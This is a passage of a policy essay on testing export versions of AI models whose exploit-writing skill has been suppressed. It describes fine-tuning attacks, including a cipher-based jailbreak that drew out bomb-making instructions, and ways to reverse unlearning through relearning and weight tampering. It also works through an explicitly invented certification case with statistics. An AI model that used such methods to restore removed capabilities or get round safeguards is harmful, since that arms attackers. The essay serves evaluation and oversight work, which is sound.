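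The team tested the auditor on eight attacks and five honest jobs. Each example in the attackers' data looked harmless by itself. In one attack, the data taught the model a cipher, so that it would answer a dangerous request only if the request was in code. The auditor worked out the cipher from the examples, used it to ask for bomb-making instructions, and decoded the reply.

With all its tools, the auditor caught 56.2% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That rate is a single false alarm, because the team audited only five honest jobs, 20 times each. When the team allowed no false alarms, the same auditor caught only 6.2% of attacks, while an auditor with a simpler set of tools caught 45.3%. When auditors could only read the data and question the models, having one auditor review the reports of ten others raised detection without false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4%.

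Those figures are from October 2025, when the auditor was Claude Sonnet 4. A current model might do much better, but attackers have better models too. At the published rates, a customer who can open several accounts would probably get an attack past the auditor.

The auditor was also looking for attacks that made models comply with requests they had been trained to refuse. A relearning attack instead restores a missing skill and, as with the Danish cookbook, may use entirely harmless data. The seller should therefore run the proxy tests for the restricted capability, with some elicitation, on every tuned copy, however harmless the training data look. A checker could test how well this works by opening ordinary customer accounts and submitting disguised relearning attacks.

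### Who could do the checking?

The US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, is the obvious candidate for this role. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, titled with the centre's new name, says the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI could therefore test an export variant beside the full model today if the seller agreed, but its published duties don't include certifying a model for export.

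The centre is also small and unsettled. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has stopped publishing its reports, and former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House.

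The UK AI Security Institute has more money and a strong record. According to the think tank CEPA, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 before its release that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. But the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026)). In November a parliamentary committee listed that and the lack of independent checks on safety claims among ten gaps in British policy (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026)). The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has since rejected a law requiring independent tests (Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026)).

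When a sale needs a licence, an export regulator can overcome this lack of power by refusing the licence until the seller cooperates. It then has to choose a checker who doesn't depend on the seller. Brundage and colleagues say that lead auditors should own no shares in the company and that no audit firm should depend on a single client. They would also prefer that companies not choose their own auditors.

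The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models under the June executive order. It objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the order's standards and decides which models meet them. The centres have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers, so they would suit tests using the full model and real exploits.

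A foreign government might not accept their verdict, because they work for the Pentagon. It might not accept CAISI's either. One of CAISI's official duties is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and a foreign regulator deciding whether to admit a model could reasonably see a conflict of interest. The buyer's government may also care more about whether the variant contains a backdoor or sends data back to the United States than about whether it can write exploits, which is what Washington wants to know.

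The buying country's own experts would probably have to take part, and some governments have such experts. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, ten countries besides Britain, including France and Japan, have institutes like Britain's. But giving those experts the full model would give them the capability that the export control is meant to withhold, and might itself need a licence.

The two governments could divide the work. A US team would test the full model, check the training records and write the worked examples. The buyer's experts would attack the variant and look for backdoors, since their country is about to receive its weights anyway. Testers from two countries have worked together before, when the British institute and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 in July. Each team would publish its results with the hash of the file it tested, so anyone could see that both tested the same variant.

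## A worked test of one export variant

No government appears to have published a certificate for an export variant, so this case is invented. A developer sells a strong programming model called Heron. It wants to deliver the weights of a second version, Heron-E, to a foreign bank that will fine-tune it on the bank's own software. The developer says Heron-E can't write exploits. To make it, the developer used an unlearning method to suppress that skill in a copy of Heron, then distilled the copy into a new model with random starting weights. An export regulator has hired a team to check the claim, and the team has both models' weights and its own computers to run them on. All figures for the two models are made up, but results credited to a named source are real.

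### A claim that can fail

"Heron-E can't write exploits" is a poor claim to test, because one simple exploit, of a kind that free models already write, would disprove it. The regulator and the developer agree on something narrower. Within a stated attack budget, no tested attack may lift Heron-E's success rate more than five percentage points above that of the best open-weight model:

G = S(Heron-E) − S(best open model) ≤ 5 points

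S is the share of exploit-writing tasks that a model solves under the strongest attack the team finds for it. G is what a buyer gains by attacking Heron-E instead of a model that anyone can download. The team attacks the open models too, because the bank could spend the same money attacking them.

Many tasks are useless for measuring G because either every model solves them or none does. The team therefore keeps only gap tasks, which Heron solves and no open model solves even after the team has attacked it. The best open model scores zero on these by construction, so G equals Heron-E's score. Five points on gap tasks is a much stricter limit than five points on a general hacking test. Selecting tasks this way is also slightly unfair to the developer, since an open model will have failed some of them through bad luck and might solve them on another try.

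The attack budget has to be as definite as the margin:

- $1 million of computing at rental prices
- four specialists in fine-tuning and software security, for 12 weeks
- up to 100,000 worked examples, some of them written by Heron
- any published research, public code or open-weight model.

A bank is unlikely to spend $1 million on writing exploits, but somebody might steal the weights from the bank. The worked examples from Heron are also better than a thief could easily get. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) recommends testing against stronger attacks than expected, just as engineers design buildings for several times the expected load. An intelligence service could still spend far more than $1 million, and the claim doesn't cover an attacker who does.

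### The comparison models

The team uses the full model, Heron, to confirm that each task is solvable.

The team picks GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash as the open models. GLM-5.3 is a demanding baseline because it can build complete exploits without human help, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. For *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of the research group Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. With about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out the flaws behind the fixes and compromised six recent Firefox releases. If Heron-E can do the same, the bank gains no ability it couldn't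 have had from a free model.

Using three open models also guards against missing the strongest one, because the lead changes often. According to UK AISI and CAISI, GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model at hacking in June 2026 and scored 24% on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 scored 32% the next month, and GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro had come out by early November.

Nobody has trained a model of Heron's size that was never taught the dangerous capability. The developer has trained a small one, which the team uses in a separate experiment described below.

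### Five rounds of attack

Attackers can combine methods, so each round keeps whatever helped in earlier rounds. No defence in *Deep Ignorance* withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

**Plain tasks.** On a sealed machine, the team gives Heron-E a program with a known flaw and asks for an exploit. It records refusals separately from failed attempts, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have written the exploit.

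Heron-E now gets a debugger, a command line, the best prompts the team can write and ten attempts at each task. The team counts a task as solved if any attempt works. This is the right rule for exploits because an attacker can run each one to see whether it works, but it would overstate the model's ability to help with laboratory work, where checking an answer may take weeks.

The team also has to decide how many tokens each attempt may use. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute allowed five attempts of 2.5 million tokens each on its shorter tasks, and up to 100 million tokens for an attack on a simulated network. The Heron team raises the limit on some practice tasks until scores stop rising, then uses that limit for every model.

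**Supplied documents.** The prompt now includes manuals, research on exploit techniques and the published fix for the flaw, but not an existing exploit for it. A model that has lost facts but kept the skill of using them should improve in this round.

**Harmless fine-tuning.** The team trains Heron-E on ordinary code and general text, as the bank plans to do. Training on Wikipedia text was enough to undo some of the unlearning methods described earlier. The team also teaches the model a harmless new skill to confirm that it can still learn.

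**Relearning attacks.** Finally, the team trains Heron-E to write exploits, first with worked examples and then with rewards for exploits that work. The worked examples would probably also bring out a skill the developer had hidden behind a password.

The settings for this training matter a great deal, as the earlier results for TAR showed. Rosati and colleagues also found that most older defences were very easy to undo with training procedures that account for the curvature of the loss. The Heron team tries five learning rates and four amounts of data, from 100 examples to 100,000, with both full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. The team runs each of these 40 combinations three times to allow for random variation in training, which makes 120 runs.

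Testing all of those 120 models on every task would cost too much. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task on tasks it solved reliably. If each attempt by Heron-E costs about $6, 300 tasks with ten attempts each cost $18,000, and doing that for all 120 models would cost almost $2.2 million. An attacker doesn't have this expense, because they need only one model that works. To reduce the cost, the team compares the 120 models on 40 practice tasks, for about $290,000, and tests only the best one on the 300 gap tasks.

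Using fresh tasks for the final measurement also avoids an inflated score. If the team picked the highest of 120 scores and reported it without retesting on new tasks, some of that score would be luck.

These are the invented results, with the strongest attack from each round:

| Attack | Gap tasks solved, out of 300 | Highest true rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain tasks | 0 | 1.0% |
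| Prompting, tools, ten attempts | 0 | 1.0% |
| With documents added | 2 | 2.1% |
| With harmless fine-tuning added | 2 | 2.1% |
| With relearning added | 7 | 4.3% |

Whether the claim holds depends on the last row. If the developer had published only the first two rows, it could have advertised a figure of 1%, which would be accurate for prompting but irrelevant to a buyer who holds the weights.

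### From a count to a limit

The right-hand column allows for luck in which tasks the team happened to use. Suppose Heron-E could really exploit a share p of all flaws like those in the test. The chance that it fails n independent tasks in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with no successes, the team sets that chance to 5% and solves for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

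For 60 tasks this gives 4.9%, and for 300 tasks it gives 1.0%. The result is approximately 3 ÷ n. So a model that fails all 60 tasks could still be able to exploit about one flaw in 20.

Real tests are often smaller than that. Kimi K3 got its own code to run in none of ExploitBench's 41 cases, but its true success rate could still be as high as 7%. Only eight of the 70 tasks AISI used to compare open and closed models are at expert level, and a model that failed all eight could still have a true success rate of 31%. A regulator who wanted 300 gap tasks would have to pay someone to build them. Newly published security fixes might be a good source, since exploits for the flaws they fix are less likely to be in a model's training data.

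If the variant solves any tasks, the team has to add up the chances of getting that many successes or fewer. Seven successes in 300 tasks is a rate of 2.3%, with an upper limit of 4.3%. Eight successes would still pass and nine would fail, so the team records that cutoff before testing. On a 60-task test, even one success would fail, because the upper limit would be 7.7%. A developer that expects its variant to solve a few tasks should want a bigger test.

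The team must also fix the number of tasks in advance. If it could add tasks whenever the result was slightly too high and stop as soon as the model passed, the 95% figure would no longer be valid.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, which is easy to get wrong. Ten attempts at one flaw don't count as ten tasks, and neither do ten flaws in the same program that all need the same trick. If 60 tasks came in 12 groups and every task in a group succeeded or failed together, the team would effectively have 12 tasks, and a score of zero would allow a true success rate of up to 22%. The Heron team avoids this as far as it can by taking each flaw from a different program or component.

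A rate of 4.3% may still be too high for some buyers. Someone who tried Heron-E on 1,000 flaws of this kind could get as many as 43 exploits that the open models wouldn't have provided. A regulator who wanted a margin of one point would need about 300 tasks with no successes, and Heron-E would fail that test.

### Comparing relearning curves

The team can't tell from seven successes whether the training revived an old skill or taught a new one. This matters because a suppressed skill might come back much faster once somebody finds a better way to revive it. The held-out-facts test can't settle the question because exploit-writing doesn't divide into independent facts, so the team needs a model that was never taught the skill for comparison.

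The developer has therefore trained three models with three billion weights each. One learned from everything and then went through unlearning. Another is a student distilled from the unlearned model, made the same way as Heron-E. The third never saw the security material. All three have the same design and learned from the same ordinary text. They are too weak for the gap tasks, so the team tests them on finding and triggering bugs in short programs. It gives each model increasing amounts of training on that skill and records the best score over all the learning rates:

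| Training examples | Unlearned | Distilled, like Heron-E | Never-taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 100 | 31% | 6% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 42% | 16% | 13% |
| 7,000 | 45% | 30% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 46% | 33% | 30% |

Before any training, the three models look identical. The team compares the curves by choosing a score, s, and working out how many examples each model needed to reach it:

R(s) = examples the altered model needs ÷ examples the never-taught model needs

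If R is close to 1, relearning takes about as many examples as learning from scratch, as it should if the capability was removed. The distilled model needs 7,000 examples to reach 30% and the never-taught model needs 10,000, so R is 0.7. The unlearned model needs fewer than 100, so its R is below 0.01. The team would compute R at several scores, because the gap between two learning curves can widen or close as training continues.

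The developer may have rescaled the weights to slow the model's learning, so the team chooses the best learning rate for each model and includes rescaling among its attacks.

Published comparisons are harder to interpret. Rosati and colleagues included the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model in their relearning tests. At the highest learning rate, it took 126 steps to pass 60% on biology questions, while models given the older defences after training took at most 66. At a third of that rate, it still hadn't passed 60% after 510 steps. Filtering may not explain the difference. The filtered model also had a different design and much less training, so it may have been a slower learner. The Heron developer's three small models avoid that problem.

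The models in the experiment were smaller than Heron-E. The result supports the removal claim for models with three billion weights but only makes it more plausible for Heron-E, because a model of Heron-E's size might need far fewer examples even if it had never seen an exploit. The certificate should therefore mention the experiment as supporting evidence without claiming that the capability was removed.

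### Attacks that nobody tried

The 4.3% limit accounts for luck in the choice of tasks, but not for the possibility that the team missed a better attack. No calculation on these results could account for that. Even if the team calculated the limit correctly, a new method published next month could get Heron-E to solve half the gap tasks.

Che and colleagues offer some evidence on how far tests can predict unseen attacks. They applied eight unlearning methods to an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, mostly to remove hazardous biology, and saved versions at several points in training, which gave them 65 unlearned models. They then used 11 attacks. Five of these searched for prompts that would bring the knowledge back. The other six were tampering attacks, which change the model's weights or its activations. These are WMDP biology scores for some of the best versions:

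| Model (scores in %) | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Fine-tuning undid representation rerouting, a form of circuit breaking, within 16 steps and with at most 128 examples, though a tester who had only prompts would have thought it almost unbreakable. A single training step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR held up, but the model could barely write fluent text, so few buyers would want it.

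Che and colleagues compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks, LoRA and full fine-tuning, with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a private prompt attack whose details most of the team didn't know, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. This result on an unfamiliar attack is the most useful one for a regulator, because it means that a model that withstands fine-tuning will probably withstand prompts that nobody has thought of yet. Neither kind of fine-tuning was reliably stronger, so the Heron team uses both.

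This is more reassuring for a hosted service than for the bank's copy of Heron-E. On a hosted service without fine-tuning, any unseen attack has to be a prompt, and the fine-tuning test gives a margin of safety against prompts. Someone who holds the weights can invent new kinds of tampering, and Che and colleagues didn't test whether one tampering attack predicts another. Their data give some reason to doubt it. Although most of the 11 attacks succeeded and failed on similar models, and three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation, the two hostile fine-tuning attacks differed from the rest and noticeably from each other.

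All 65 models also came from one small model, and the tests were multiple-choice questions about biology. Good tools might improve exploit-writing more than a small amount of fine-tuning does, so the rule that fine-tuning beats prompting could easily fail for that task. The Heron team therefore tests its fine-tuned models with all the tools and documents attached.

The relearning curves are probably the better guide to tampering attacks that nobody has tried. If Heron-E lacks the skill, a new method for reviving hidden skills won't work, and an attacker will have to find a more efficient way to teach it.

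### The certificate and its expiry date

Heron-E passes, and the regulator issues a certificate with these entries:

- the hash of the delivered file
- the claim, the five-point margin and the attack budget
- the open models used for comparison, with their versions
- the strongest result: 7 of 300 gap tasks, with an upper limit of 4.3%
- the types of attack tried, and a statement that the certificate covers no others
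- the relearning experiment on the small models, as supporting evidence
- Heron-E's score on a general hacking test, so that readers can see what it can do as well as how it compares
- the issue date, 5 December 2026, and an expiry date six months later.

The certificate needs an expiry date because both halves of the formula will change. Better attacks and better tools will raise S(Heron-E). The regulator can keep the gap tasks secret, retest Heron-E on them with each important new attack, and withdraw the certificate if it solves nine.

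Meanwhile, better open models will raise S(best open model). That makes the claim easier to meet, but removing the skill from Heron-E then achieves less. Once a free model solves most of the gap tasks, a thief gains little by attacking Heron-E, and the regulator has little reason to insist that the bank buy Heron-E instead of Heron.

That could happen quickly. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Barry more recently estimated, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. If Heron is as good as the best closed models of December 2026, open models should catch up with it around June or July 2027.

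The real gap may be slightly shorter, since AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full capabilities. It could also widen. AISI warned that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026, though GLM-5.3 seems to have made much of that progress by August.

A test that every model fails can also go out of date within months. Closed models began solving Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios in early 2026, a few months after every publicly tested model had scored zero on them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a similar change on the institute's hardest simulated network, which has stronger defences than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed. If the usual gap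 between closed and downloadable models holds, a model that can do this will be available to download by mid-2027.

The short gap makes the regulator's problem more manageable. Heron-E has to resist attack only until an open model can do the same things, and it is easier to judge whether a much better attack will appear within six months than whether one ever will. This reasoning applies only to hacking. AISI says its estimate can't be applied to other capabilities, so a variant said to lack biological-weapons knowledge might have to resist attack for much longer. Heron-E might have to as well if governments stopped developers from releasing stronger open models.

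The certificate's expiry has little effect on a sale that has already gone through. The regulator can block further deliveries of Heron-E and require a new test, but the bank keeps its copy. If a better attack appears in February, it will work on that copy whether or not the certificate has expired. The regulator therefore has to decide before delivery whether it could accept the bank, or someone who stole the copy, having Heron's full exploit-writing ability a few months before everyone else.
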